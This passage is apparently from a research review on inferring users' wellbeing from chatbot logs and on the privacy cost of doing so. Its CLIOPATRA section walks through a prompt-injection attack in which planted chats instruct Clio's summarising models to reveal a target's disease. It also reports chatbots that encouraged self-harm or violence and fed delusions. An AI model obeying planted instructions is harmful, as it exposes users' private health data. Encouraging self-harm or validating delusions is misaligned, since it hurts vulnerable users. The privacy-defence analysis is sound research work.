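All of these differences were statistically significant after a correction for testing many measures at once. They also held after adjustment for age, gender and other characteristics. Adjusting for gender mattered because women made up 58% of the higher-scoring group and 43% of the other group. In a subset weighted toward health conversations, the higher-scoring group sought emotional support in 11.3% of conversations, about twice the other group's 5.3%.

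Loneliness rates differed clearly between the two groups, but they are weak evidence about any one person. The higher-scoring group's rate was nearly three times the other group's, yet 2.2% of a typical history of about 100 conversations is only two conversations. The group below the depression cutoff was also almost three times as large, so if everyone had the same number of conversations, slightly more than half of the conversations labeled lonely would come from that group.

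The PHQ-8 asks about the past two weeks, but the histories often covered more than a year, which may weaken the comparison. Sehgal and colleagues therefore repeated it using only the 14 days before the survey. Loneliness conversations made up 3.2% of the higher-scoring group's use and 0.9% of the other group's, a wider gap than before. The estimates were less certain because participants typically had only seven conversations in that period. The differences in topics and late-night use remained significant, but those in pronouns and absolutist words were no longer significant, so word counts were a less dependable sign of a person's recent state.

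Nobody checked GPT-4o mini's labels for topics like loneliness against human readers' judgments, and Sehgal and colleagues call the labels exploratory and unvalidated. If the model made random mistakes equally often in both groups, the true differences are probably larger than the table shows. But if it was more likely to apply the loneliness label to conversations that also mentioned depression, the true differences could be smaller.

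The study also found that, in health and mental health conversations, ChatGPT recommended professional help at nearly the same rate to both groups (16.9% for the higher-scoring group and 16.0% for the other). It appeared to agree uncritically with the higher-scoring group more often, but this difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for topic, model version and similar factors. Its replies to the higher-scoring group used words such as "really" and "trying" more often, presumably because the two groups brought it different problems.

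### Predicting who is depressed

Sehgal and colleagues then tried to predict from language alone which participants had scored 10 or more. They trained statistical models on some participants and tested them on others, using individual words, topics, or categories from a psychological dictionary. The best model used dictionary categories in the users' own messages and reached an AUROC of 0.591, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

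At its default cutoff, the model, which used the language of the whole chat history, had a precision of 0.341 and a recall of 0.487. It flagged about 278 people, including about 95 of the 195 who were above the depression cutoff. It missed the other 100 or so, and about 183 of its flags were wrong. Picking 278 participants at random would have found about 71 of the 195, which is 24 fewer than the model found.

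| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHQ-8 of 10 or more | 95 | 100 | 195 |
| PHQ-8 below 10 | 183 | 388 | 571 |
| Total | 278 | 488 | 766 |

The model classified 63% of participants correctly, compared with 75% for a program that flagged nobody. If the base rate were 10% instead of 25% and the error rates stayed the same, only about one flag in seven would be correct.

Sehgal and colleagues conclude that the prediction is too weak for screening, and their results support this. But the 0.591 comes from one type of model, so it doesn't set a limit on what can be inferred from logs. That model didn't use the time of day or the labels for loneliness and self-blame, some of which separated the groups better than pronouns did. A current language model given a person's full history might also detect what dictionary categories miss. Before claiming that such a system works, researchers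 would have to test it on people whose scores were not used to build it.

### Stated reasons and actual chats on Character.AI

Researchers can also ask people why they use a chatbot, then check whether their logged conversations fit the answer. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,131 US adults who used Character.AI. Of them, 237 also donated chat histories, which contained 4,664 sessions and 464,687 messages.

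When survey respondents had to choose one main reason for using chatbots, 11.8% chose companionship. Yet 51.0% used words such as "friend", "companion" or "romantic partner" to describe their relationship with the chatbot they used most. Among those who donated chats, 92.9% had at least one session that the classifier labeled as companionship.

Much of the gap comes from how each measure works, so the gap alone doesn't show that people hide or fail to notice their real reasons. The survey question can undercount companionship because it allowed only one answer, while 41.4% of participants described relationships that fitted several types of use. The chat figure can overcount it because a single session that looked like companionship was enough to count a person. Donors shared about 20 sessions each on average. If each session had a 10% chance of looking like companionship, 88% of people with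 20 sessions would have at least one.

The 92.9% figure is also hard to reconcile with the paper's report that 47.8% of donors who had not named companionship as their main use had at least one such session. Both figures can be right only if at least 86% of the donors had named companionship, but only 11.8% of respondents did in the full survey. At least one of the two figures must be wrong or mislabeled.

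Fiction also makes the chats hard to interpret. Romantic or intimate role-play appeared in 68.0% of the donated sessions. A user who acts out a love story with a vampire may be right to call it entertainment, since the user knows the purpose of the chat better than someone reading the log. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that such scenes may be part of a story and not an ongoing relationship.

The study nevertheless provides some of the best evidence that labels from logs can track wellbeing. Participants answered six questions about life satisfaction, mood, loneliness, support and belonging. Donors with a larger share of companionship sessions reported lower wellbeing (coefficient −0.27, 95% confidence interval −0.46 to −0.09). So did people who named companionship as their main reason or described the chatbot as a companion. All three measures of companionship were therefore associated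 with lower wellbeing, although one came entirely from an automated reading of the chats.

The log and survey measures did not agree on everything. People with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to name companionship as their main reason, but their chats did not contain a larger share of it (the estimate was almost exactly zero, with a wide margin of error). The two measures may therefore identify partly different people, even though both are linked to lower wellbeing. Donors also chose which conversations to share and had to install a browser extension to share them. Zhang and colleagues corrected statistically for who donated, but this can't recover the sessions that donors did not share.

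### Nineteen people who came to harm

Moore and colleagues instead studied the chat logs of 19 people who had reported psychological harm from chatbot use, or whose family members had reported it for them. Many came through the Human Line Project, a support organization for such users, and journalists referred some others. One participant had died by suicide while exchanging messages with the chatbot. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o.

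Users expressed delusional beliefs in 15.5% of their messages. In 21.2% of their messages, the chatbots implied that they were sentient, and in 37.5% they attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas. All 19 users treated the chatbot as sentient at some point, and all expressed friendship or romantic interest toward it. Conversations tended to continue for more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest as after other messages at a similar point in the conversation.

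The chatbots responded inconsistently when users expressed suicidal or violent thoughts. After suicidal thoughts, they discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of cases, and encouraged or enabled self-harm in 9.9%. After violent thoughts, they discouraged violence in 16.7% of cases and encouraged it in a third. Even a few replies that encourage harm are serious, but these percentages are rough because they come from 69 suicidal and 82 violent messages.

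The study is a valuable record of how these conversations went, but it includes no unharmed users, so it cannot show which features distinguish these conversations from harmless ones. Chatbots flatter many people, and some unharmed users tell a chatbot that they love it. If chatbots attribute grand significance to ordinary heavy users as often as they do to the users in these 19 logs, that label would be useless as a warning sign.

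The same gap prevents anyone from calculating precision. The Stanford sample can help estimate how many harmed users a classifier would catch, but not how many unharmed users it would flag by mistake. If serious harm is rare, the number of mistaken flags largely determines whether the system is usable.

The researchers excluded logs that showed no evidence of delusions, so finding delusional thinking in every remaining log doesn't show how common it is among harmed users in general. Two participants supplied almost half of the messages, so percentages calculated across all messages depend heavily on those two. The researchers also had no diagnoses or measures of mental health outcomes, although journalists' reporting corroborated the events in some cases.

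Moore and colleagues say their codes describe what happened to their participants and should not be used to classify other people's conversations as delusional. A useful next step would be to apply the same codes to equally heavy users who report no harm, matched for conversation length and the model they used.

### Clear differences between groups, weak identification of individuals

Language can match people's own reports much more closely in other settings. A 2026 study of speech found correlations of up to 0.8, whereas Sehgal and colleagues' AUROC of 0.591 is equivalent to a correlation below 0.2, assuming that the scores follow a bell curve. But the speech researchers prompted people to talk, which gave every participant a chance to say something relevant. A ChatGPT user may have a terrible month and ask only about tax forms. The Instagram study described earlier also used unprompted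 messages, and its best correlation was 0.38. The speech result is therefore a poor guide to how closely estimates from chatbot logs, which people produce for other reasons, will match users' own reports.

Those logs repeatedly show differences between groups. Lonelier people in the trial showed more affective cues, and people with more depressive symptoms had more conversations about loneliness. These differences are unlikely to be due to chance, but the groups overlap so heavily that the differences identify individuals poorly.

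The loneliness gap in the Pennsylvania study was 0.38 standard deviations. With 195 people in one group and 571 in the other, chance alone typically produces a gap of about 0.08, so the observed gap is very hard to explain as chance. But the two groups still overlap heavily. If each group's rates followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the higher-scoring group would have a higher rate of lonely conversations than a randomly chosen person from the other group only about 61% of the time. Recruiting ten times as many people would make the estimate of the gap more precise, but it would not reduce the overlap.

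## Why do logs and surveys disagree, and can either show what the chatbot caused?

Logs and surveys can disagree even when a classifier reads every message correctly and the user answers every question honestly.

### Four sources of disagreement

Many of users' feelings never appear in the log. Some of the best evidence comes from medicine, where doctors ask patients directly about their symptoms. *Conversation as Measurement in Clinical Encounters* (Chen, Mau and colleagues, 2026) compared 245 transcripts of ear, nose and throat appointments with 273 questionnaires about voice, cough and swallowing problems. Patients had usually completed the questionnaires shortly before the appointment. The researchers had GPT-5 fill in the same questionnaires from the transcripts and instructed it to abstain when it found no direct evidence.

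It abstained on 63% of the questions. When it answered, it was off by about one point on average on a 0-to-4 scale, and it tended to rate symptoms as milder than patients had. In the voice questionnaire, evidence was missing most often for social and emotional effects, such as feeling left out of conversations, and less often for practical ones, such as being hard to hear.

One of the researchers checked 120 of the model's answers and abstentions and judged that the transcripts supported all of them. The researcher saw the model's decisions first, which makes agreement more likely, but the check still suggests that patients left a lot unsaid. Chatbot users probably leave out even more, because nobody asks them about their symptoms.

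A log also contains words that aren't about the user's own life. A man who asks a chatbot how to help his suicidal brother may use much the same words as a man who is suicidal himself, and users writing fiction or role-playing express feelings that belong to their characters. In the Instagram study by Ding and colleagues, one model treated talk about someone else being blocked as indirect evidence about the participant's own experience.

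Logs and surveys also often cover different periods. The Pennsylvania study, for example, compared long ChatGPT histories with a depression questionnaire covering two weeks. If someone was depressed in spring but well by November, a log full of distress and a low November score could both be accurate.

Most of a person's life happens outside the chat. Participants in the OpenAI and MIT trial used ChatGPT for a little over five minutes a day, or about half a percent of their waking time. Their loneliness scores could reflect events they never mentioned to ChatGPT, such as a new relationship or a lost job.

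### What ten models could infer from teenagers' messages

The Instagram study avoids some of these problems and still finds large disagreements. Its 80 participants, aged 12 to 18, came from a larger study that deliberately recruited many adolescents at high risk of suicidal behavior. They donated about 2.41 million messages and had written roughly a third of them. The typical archive covered two years, but the eight questionnaires asked about the past month, so Ding and colleagues gave the models only messages from a matching 30-day period.

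The ten models ran on secure computers, and no researcher read the messages. In the most successful method, a program searched each archive for everyday phrases that might express the experience in question, rather than for the questionnaire's own wording. Each model then predicted the adolescent's score from the passages found. The table shows this method's results, averaged over the models.

| What the questionnaire measured | Correlation with real scores | Closeness to real scores | Placed in the right quarter of the scale | Spread of predictions, relative to real scores |
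|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talking about mental health online | 0.38 | 82% | 51% | 0.92 |
| Discrimination online | 0.31 | 87% | 61% | 0.95 |
| Bad experiences with peers | 0.27 | 92% | 90% | 1.10 |
| Sleep disturbance from social media | 0.05 | 74% | 30% | 0.74 |
| Belonging | 0.05 | 76% | 31% | 0.50 |
| Comparing oneself with others | −0.14 | 83% | 51% | 0.45 |
| Social support | −0.22 | 69% | 26% | 0.58 |
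| Problematic internet use | −0.23 | 74% | 36% | 0.55 |

The models did best on the top three rows, which concern things that can happen in the messages. With about 80 participants, each correlation is uncertain by roughly 0.2 in either direction, so the three clearly positive correlations are probably real, while the negative ones could be due to chance. The results give no evidence that the models could distinguish adolescents who felt more supported from those who felt less supported.

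Closeness can be high even when a model has learned nothing about individuals. Suppose five teenagers score 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 on a scale from 1 to 7, and a model predicts 4 for all of them. Its average error is 1.2 points on a six-point range, so its closeness is 80%. If it instead predicts 4.2, 4.1, 4.0, 3.9 and 3.8, it ranks the teenagers in reverse order, but its closeness is still 78%. The models' results for comparing oneself with others are similar, with 83% closeness, less than half of the real spread and a slightly negative correlation.

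To find out how the errors arose, Ding and colleagues analyzed 204 of the models' written explanations, half from low-error predictions and half from high-error ones. One explanation cited friends listening and offering practical help, and the model predicted a support score of 3.8 for an adolescent who had reported 0. Another discounted several supportive exchanges as casual or as help the adolescent had given to others, and the model predicted 0 for someone who had reported 3.2. A third counted affectionate emojis and shared activities as proof of belonging, and the model predicted the maximum score of 7 for an adolescent who had reported 2.

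Missing evidence also caused errors. One model found no sign that social media was making an adolescent anxious or crowding out other activities, so it predicted a problematic use score of 0. The adolescent had reported 3.33. These examples are some of the worst predictions in the study, so they don't show how often a model makes such errors.

Searching for everyday phrases improved most of the predictions, but the closeness of the social support predictions fell from 73% to 69%. Finding more comforting messages gives the model more evidence that friends offered comfort, but no information about whether it helped, and someone who receives a lot of comfort may need a lot.

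### What carries over to chatbot logs

The difference between support offered and support felt should matter for chatbot logs too. Chatbot replies are often warm, and a classifier may count "I'm so sorry, that sounds exhausting" as comfort the user received, even if the user closed the app feeling no better. The closeness problem also applies to any scale on which most people score near the average.

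The correlations found in Instagram messages may not hold for chatbot logs. Some people tell a chatbot plainly how they feel, and a sentence such as "my friends try, but I still feel alone" includes the user's own judgment of their friends' support, which a kind message from a friend does not. A log with many such statements could allow better predictions than Instagram messages do. But it contains no messages from friends, so a model would probably be worse at detecting bullying or exclusion.

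The choice of models may also contribute to the disagreement. Ding and colleagues needed models they could run locally, so they used open-weight ones with between 8 and 120 billion parameters. Stronger models might keep better track of who said what to whom, but they still couldn't recover a feeling that nobody expressed. Photos, videos and other non-text messages made up 14% of the archive, and the models received only labels in their place.

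Unlike a stored archive, a chatbot can ask the user questions. Ding and colleagues suggest that a system could point out supportive exchanges and ask how the person experienced them, or point out late-night activity and ask whether it affected their sleep. They have not tested this, but it would at least let the system report that the evidence is insufficient, an answer the models in their study rarely treated as final.

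### Why survey answers are not the truth either

Whether to believe the log or the survey depends on what researchers want to measure. If they want to know whether someone felt supported, that person's own judgment is part of what they are measuring. The log may be the better record of how often someone did something. Ding and colleagues cite earlier findings that people's impressions of their own technology use are not interchangeable with records of it.

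One of Ding and colleagues' examples may show a survey error. A model detected several mentions of suicidal thoughts in an adolescent's messages, and replies to friends who had confided in the adolescent. It predicted a score of 3.5 for talking about mental health online, but the adolescent had reported 0. Ding and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the model mixing up whose difficulties the messages were about. But the questionnaire also counted conversations about friends' difficulties. If the model identified those replies correctly, a score of 0 is hard to explain unless the adolescent forgot the conversations, understood the question differently or preferred not to say.

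Volunteers also differ from people who don't answer. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 US users of Character.AI, and 439 of them again about a year later. Largely the same researchers collected the donated Character.AI chats described earlier. Most of the dropout occurred because about 60% of the original participants were no longer active on the recruitment site. But participants who started with lower wellbeing were more likely to return, and those who used chatbots intensively were less likely to.

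Average life satisfaction fell from 4.99 out of 7 in the first survey to 4.41 in the second, but some of that drop must come from a change in who answered. Hundreds of people who took the first survey didn't take the second, and they tended to be more satisfied than those who did.

The survey scales were also a problem in the OpenAI and MIT trial, because most participants started with almost no emotional dependence or problematic use. Fang and colleagues report average starting scores of 1.45 for dependence and 1.20 for problematic use, where 1 is the lowest possible score. On the five dependence questions, that is a total of about 7, when the minimum is 5. Scores this low can hardly fall, so the trial was poorly suited to detecting a version of ChatGPT that reduces dependence. They also confirm that the dependence classifier had few strongly dependent participants to detect.

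Researchers also disagree about what the dependence scales measure. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating*, a 2026 review of research on problematic AI use, covers work that defines addiction to generative AI as excessive attachment and difficulty stopping. That definition combines two separate ideas, since a person can be attached to something without losing control over it. The review also describes research that treats feeling "incomplete" without AI as a sign of an emotional bond, though practical reliance could produce the same feeling.

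*A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* reports that researchers either adapt their measures of AI dependence from scales for social media, smartphone or internet addiction, or write their own. It warns that some of these measures may not distinguish emotional dependence from dependence on a useful tool. Time spent doesn't show whether a user is emotionally dependent either. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* points out that two people can use a chatbot equally often, one for casual enjoyment and the other to manage their emotions.

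There is also little basis for treating a strong bond as an illness. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, a systematic review, concludes that the available evidence does not establish emotional dependency on companion AI as a clinical disorder. *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable*, an editorial, proposes asking instead whether a person repeatedly struggles to adapt when the relationship changes, and whether this disrupts their life. It describes a 15-item scale, developed by Kasturiratna and Hartanto with 1,259 participants, that separates emotional closeness from using AI in place of human contact. Separate scores like these would make better tests for classifiers, because a classifier whose labels match a score that mixes closeness, substitution and practical reliance could be detecting any of the three.

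### The trial's puzzle

Even perfect measurements would not show what caused a change. The OpenAI and MIT trial contains a good example in three correlations that Phang and colleagues report:

- Participants who socialized less at the start spent slightly more time with ChatGPT (−0.09).
- Participants who spent more time with ChatGPT tended to socialize less by the end (−0.217).
- Participants who socialized less at the start tended to socialize more by the end (−0.069).

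The first two seem to imply that the least social participants would decline the most, but the third shows that they tended to improve. (The paper's text mislabels the third correlation as one with time spent, but its figure shows starting socialization.)

The three results are easier to reconcile given their size. If starting socialization affected the later change only through time spent, we would expect a correlation between them of −0.09 × −0.217, or about 0.02. This is so close to zero that almost any other influence could reverse its sign.

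One likely influence is regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high or low scores to be followed by scores closer to the average. A score reflects both a person's usual level and temporary circumstances, such as the flu or a visit from old friends. People with very low scores are more likely than others to have been having a bad week when they answered, so their next score is likely to be higher.

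The table shows four people whose usual levels never change. Each day, chance adds or subtracts one point. The second score is the average we would expect over many repetitions.

| Usual level | First score | Expected second score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | +1 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | −1 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | +1 |
| 4 | 5 | 4 | −1 |

The person with the lowest first score appears to improve and the person with the highest appears to decline, while the group average stays at 3. In general, if the average and spread of the scores stay the same,

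expected change = (*r* − 1) × (first score − average)

where *r* is the correlation between the two sets of scores. In this example *r* is 0.5, so someone who starts two points below the average gains one point.

The trial's scores were much more stable than this. Fang and colleagues found a coefficient of 0.87 between starting and final socialization, so a one-point difference between two participants at the start would shrink on average to 0.87 points by the end. They acknowledge that regression to the mean could explain this narrowing, as could the limits of the scale, since someone who starts at the top can't go up. Phang and colleagues found a negative correlation between starting score and change for all four outcomes, as regression to the mean predicts.

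Regression to the mean can also make a useless safety feature look successful. Suppose a company finds the person who scored 1 in the table, shows them a message about seeing friends, and surveys them again a month later. Their expected score is 2 even if the message has no effect. To find out whether the message helped, the company could withhold it from a random half of the low scorers and compare the two halves, because regression to the mean would affect both equally.

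### A year with AI companions

Surveying the same people twice can at least show what came first. In their Character.AI study, Zhang and colleagues ran two surveys, 12 months apart on average. They measured how intensively people used chatbots, whether they used them for companionship and how much they disclosed to them, and asked six questions about wellbeing.

People who used chatbots more intensively at the start tended to do so a year later. A difference of one standard deviation at the start went with a difference of 0.43 standard deviations later. These people also tended to use chatbots more for companionship and to disclose more to them a year later, even after the researchers accounted for how much they had done so at the start. This is reasonable evidence that companionship can develop out of frequent use.

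The paper's subtitle, "Sustained AI Companionship Predicts Lower Well-Being Through Lower Human Interaction," suggests a much stronger link with wellbeing than the results show. Use in the first survey had no significant direct association with wellbeing a year later (−0.03 for intensity). The indirect association, through use in the second survey, was significant but also only −0.03. Together they total about −0.06, so people who differed by one standard deviation in intensity of chatbot use differed on average by only about 0.06 standard deviations in later wellbeing.

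The indirect association also depends on a link within the second survey, where participants who reported using chatbots more also reported lower wellbeing. Chatbot use may have lowered their wellbeing, or a bad few months may have led them to use chatbots more. The second possibility is a serious one, because *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* describes a meta-analysis in which Dong and colleagues examined 21 papers and found positive associations between chatbot use and loneliness in both directions.

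Zhang and colleagues can't show that chatbots displaced human company, because they asked about time spent with others in person only in the second survey and so couldn't tell whether it had fallen. Participants who used chatbots more did spend less time with others, and those who spent less time with others had lower wellbeing. But some may have had few people to see before they started using Character.AI.

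To check whether the timing mattered, the researchers simulated chatbot use at points between the surveys by combining each person's two reported values in different proportions. The association between chatbot use and wellbeing stayed negative but weakened as the first survey's value was given more weight. The simulated values came from the same two reports, so they add no information about what people did between the surveys.

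Zhang and colleagues could have used their two surveys to test whether low wellbeing at the start predicted heavier use a year later, but their models of later use did not include starting wellbeing. A third survey would make it easier to distinguish people who usually have low wellbeing and use chatbots a lot from people whose wellbeing falls after their use rises. The researchers recommend three or more surveys, frequent short questionnaires or continuous logging.

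### Comparison groups without a trial

Researchers can also look for a comparison group in existing data. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, identified 3,451 Reddit users who wrote about "my Replika" or "my Rep", meaning their companion on the app Replika. They collected these users' Reddit posts and comments from the year before and the year after their first activity in a Replika forum. They compared them with people who discussed chatbots such as ChatGPT, people who discussed voice assistants such as Alexa, and people who had not posted about AI assistants.

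The researchers matched users with similar histories and compared how much each group's language changed. For example, if posts expressing loneliness rose from 10 to 14 per thousand among Replika users and from 10 to 12 per thousand in a comparison group, the estimated effect of Replika would be two posts per thousand. This removes the effects of events that affected everyone, such as a pandemic or a long winter. Relative to the comparison group, Replika users' language about loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts increased, as did their expressions of grief and their focus on other people.

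This is stronger evidence than a rising trend in Replika users alone, but it does not rule out events that affected only those users as the cause. People may try a companion app because someone has died or left, and the increase in grief-related language fits that explanation well. They may also have started using the app weeks or months before their first forum post. The outcome measured is again language, and joining a forum where others discuss loneliness could lead someone to write about it more often without becoming lonelier.

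### What a sound validation would need

A convincing test of wellbeing classifiers would link logs to repeated surveys of the same people, with their consent. With three or more identically worded surveys, researchers could test whether the labels change before, after or at the same time as how people feel. The logs should cover the period each survey asks about. Researchers should also report whether the labels rank people correctly, as well as how close the predictions come to the survey scores, and include a label for cases with too little evidence.

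Serious problems are rare, so researchers need to recruit carefully. If 0.15% of users had a worrying attachment to a chatbot, a random sample would need about 67,000 people to include 100 of them. Researchers could survey fewer people by inviting many of the users a classifier flags and a smaller random share of the rest, then weighting the answers to represent everyone. If they invited only flagged users, they couldn't find out how many people the classifier misses.

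Researchers should measure some outcomes using sources other than the chat and the user's questionnaire. Someone in a low mood may give gloomier answers to every question that day, which can create associations between unrelated things. Sleep records, missed days of work or a relative's observations would avoid this problem. Researchers should also measure time spent with other people from the start, to see whether it falls.

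Showing what the chatbot caused also requires a comparison group. Phang and colleagues' trial had no group without a chatbot, which they say they would change. A new trial could ask some regular users to stop or cut back for a month while others continued as usual. Its results would apply most directly to people willing to take a break, who may be the least dependent users. Researchers could not ethically assign a person in crisis to heavier use, so evidence about the most serious cases will probably have to come from careful comparisons of existing users.

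Researchers also need to repeat these tests across languages and age groups. The OpenAI and MIT trial and the Character.AI surveys covered English-speaking adults in the United States, and the Instagram participants were American adolescents. A classifier's overall recall could hide poor performance in one language. If 90% of real cases write in English and 10% in Hindi, a classifier that finds 80% of the English cases but only 30% of the Hindi ones still has an overall recall of 75%. The surveys also need to be checked in each group, because a translated loneliness scale may not measure quite what the original does, and a question about friends can mean something different at 14 than at 80.

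## What does the inference cost users in privacy?

A classifier that labels someone "lonely" or "potentially dependent" creates sensitive information that the person may never have given anyone. A user who types "You're the only one I can talk to" to a chatbot hasn't told the company that they are lonely. The label is also far easier to use than the conversation behind it, because once it is stored with an account, the company can sort users by "dependence" in a second instead of spending days reading a year of each person's chats.

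Wrong labels can hurt people too. If a novelist's murder scene is mislabeled, a stranger might read the rest of the draft. A teenager whose parents get a mistaken warning about self-harm may have to tell them what the conversation was really about, even if the teenager isn't ready to. Few users can correct such mistakes, because few know what labels a company has given them.

### Labels without text

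In OpenAI's platform study, no person read the conversations, and Phang and colleagues stored only the category labels for the study, not the text. But they tied the labels to each user's internal identifier so they could follow people over time. They also used the identifier to match heavy users' survey answers with their labels, and analyzed the control group's answers only in aggregate. They report that they did not use the identifier to connect the labels or answers to any other data.

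This design keeps employees from reading intimate conversations, but the labels are revealing on their own. A row might show that user 48213 sought emotional support in 60% of conversations and calls ChatGPT a friend, and anyone who can look up the identifier can find out who that is. Users' privacy therefore depends on who can open both the labels and the records that link identifiers to people, and on how long the company keeps them.

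### Reporting groups instead of people

Anthropic's Clio, the tool that Sharma and colleagues used for their severity ratings, reports on groups of conversations instead of individual users. Anthropic now calls it Anthropic Insights. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe four layers of protection:

- A model summarizes each conversation, with instructions to leave out private details.
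- Clio groups similar summaries and discards groups with too few conversations or accounts.
- A model describes each remaining group, again with instructions to leave out private details.
- A model reads the descriptions, and Clio drops any group whose description contains private information.

Tamkin and colleagues define private information broadly, as anything that could identify a person, a village of 100 people or a business with 15 people. In their test on 5,000 conversations, no group description contained private information.

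The minimum group sizes also hide rare problems. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse, and the same must be true of a single user in crisis. They also warn that a result could expose something sensitive about a community without identifying any of its members.

These protections apply to research. When Anthropic uses Clio to look for violations of its policies, it turns off the minimum group sizes and the final check, and results can be traced to accounts. Only a small number of authorized employees can see them, and Anthropic does not act automatically on Clio's groups alone. Anthropic promises in *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data* that Clio never analyzes a specific individual's behavior, but this describes the research setting. With different settings, the same software can help find particular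 people. Tamkin and colleagues estimate that analyzing 100,000 conversations costs $48.81, so cost would not stop a less careful company from doing the same.

### Differential privacy

Clio's protections depend partly on models following instructions, so nobody can prove how much its results might reveal. Differential privacy makes such a proof possible by adding random noise to the results.

Suppose a company reports each week how many users in a small town its classifier labels as lonely. The count is five one week and four the next, after a woman closes her account. A neighbor who knows that she left, and that nothing else changed, can work out that she was one of the five. If the company adds noise of about one person to each count, the neighbor can no longer tell. Noise of that size changes a count of five by about 20% but has almost no effect on a count of a million.

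Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, give the formal definition. Let *x* and *x*′ be two datasets that differ by one record, and let *M* be the randomized method that produces the results. The method is differentially private if, for every set of possible results *E*,

Pr[*M*(*x*) ∈ *E*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*x*′) ∈ *E*] + δ

Epsilon (ε), often called the privacy budget, limits how much one record can change the chance of any result. A smaller ε gives more privacy. Delta (δ) is a small allowance for exceptions to that limit. For a simple count, a standard method adds noise that changes the result by 1/ε on average, which is about one person when ε is 1 and about ten when ε is 0.1.

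The table shows the most that someone could learn about whether a particular record was in the data if they initially thought there was a 10% chance that it was. It assumes δ is zero.

| ε | Largest change in the odds | Highest the 10% suspicion could rise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 1.04 times | 10.4% |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 23% |
| 4 | 55 times | 86% |
| 25 | 72 billion times | Almost 100% |

Urania, the system that Liu and colleagues built at Google, applies this idea to summaries of chatbot logs. It groups conversations with a differentially private method, adds noise to each group's size and skips groups that look too small. A model then chooses up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a fixed list, which has about 200 words in some versions. The system adds noise to the keyword counts and gives only the most frequent keywords to the model that writes the group's description.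 That model isn't given any conversations, so it can't repeat private details from them. But the descriptions will probably miss grief if the list has no word for it.

Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, used Urania on 2.1 million Gemini conversations about creating and editing images. They could describe hundreds of groups with a total ε of at most 0.04, which is a very strong privacy guarantee. But the noise added to protect privacy prevented precise comparisons of the language people used in different categories.

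Research on wellbeing would probably lose more, because the conditions it studies are rare. At OpenAI's published rate of 0.15%, a group of 10,000 users would include about 15 with signs of heightened attachment. If researchers used a privacy budget of 0.04 for that count alone, the noise would average 25 users.

The privacy guarantee in Tucker-Ray and colleagues' study also applies to each conversation rather than each person. For someone with 100 conversations in the data, the limit on what the results reveal could be 100 times looser, with an ε of 4 instead of 0.04. People who confide in a chatbot every day would therefore have the least protection.

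Differential privacy also applies only to what a company releases, so the company can still read its own logs. And if a study finds that people with depression chat more at night, an employer or insurer could apply that finding to someone who was never in the data.

### An attack on Clio

Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, tested whether an outsider could make Clio reveal someone's illness. They ran their own copy of Clio on 1,000 public conversations, to which they added an invented medical conversation as the target. They repeated this for 100 targets. The attack works as follows:

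1. The attacker knows the target's age, gender and one symptom, and writes a chat that mentions them, so that Clio is likely to group it with the target's.
2. The chat also contains instructions telling Clio's models to include the target's disease in the group description.
3. The attacker submits 49 copies. With a minimum group size of 50, the group survives only if the target's conversation joins it.
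4. The attacker reads the disease in the published description.

When Claude models ran Clio, the attack found the right disease for 34 of the 100 targets, compared with 22 for a model guessing from age, gender and symptom alone. A more cautious version, which answered only when a description named a disease, answered for 17 targets and was right every time. With Qwen models, it answered for 65 and was right about 98% of the time.

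Clio's final check should have removed these descriptions. In a separate test, Annamalai and colleagues gave the check 163 descriptions from which the attack had extracted a disease, and it flagged none of them. It gave more than half the best possible privacy rating, partly because age, gender and common symptoms looked harmless individually. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026), an audit of 179,057 ChatGPT conversations, uses a stricter standard, counting an age, gender or occupation as a privacy risk even when a user shares it to explain a medical question.

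Urania resisted the attack better. With Claude models and a privacy budget (ε) of 25, only 48% of the cautious attack's answers were right, even though a budget that large provides almost no formal privacy guarantee.

Anthropic considers such an attack possible but impractical. In its *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), it argues that an attacker would not know the research question or the sampling period in advance. The planted chats would also have to be picked in the random sample and then pass automated and human review. If a study samples 1% of conversations, there is a 99% chance that it leaves out the target's, however good the attack is. Annamalai and colleagues' results also weakened with more data. With Claude models and 100,000 conversations, the cautious attack exposed 2% of the targets, even though the attacker knew five symptoms.

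Anthropic also gave a team at Imperial College London two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits to try to identify users from results it was about to publish, and the team identified nobody. Annamalai and colleagues object that the audit did not consider attackers who plant conversations. They add that outside researchers or their acquaintances may know a study's design beforehand.

Published summaries currently seem to pose little risk to most users. The risk is greater for someone with a determined enemy who already knows a lot about them, such as an abusive former partner. The failure of Clio's final check is still worrying, because a check that misses a named disease next to an age and gender adds little protection beyond the other layers.

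### Checking the labels requires less privacy

Anthropic says it would reassess these privacy risks if it supported research that follows people over time. But testing wellbeing labels properly requires such research, which depends on long histories, linked surveys and readable transcripts. Each of these makes a person easier to identify.

A 2026 pilot, described in Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), illustrates this conflict. Three outside groups each used Clio to study roughly 250,000 conversations. One group, a University of Oxford lab, looked at how people feel while using Claude. The researchers wrote questions, Claude answered them for every conversation, and the researchers saw only categories and percentages. Anthropic acknowledges that a poorly worded question can misrepresent conversations and that such errors are hard to catch when nobody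 can read the originals. It removed one of the Oxford lab's questions because it strongly suspected that the wording had produced misleading descriptions.

The groups could first test their questions on WildChat, a public dataset whose conversations they could read. But some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on Claude data, because people use the two services differently.

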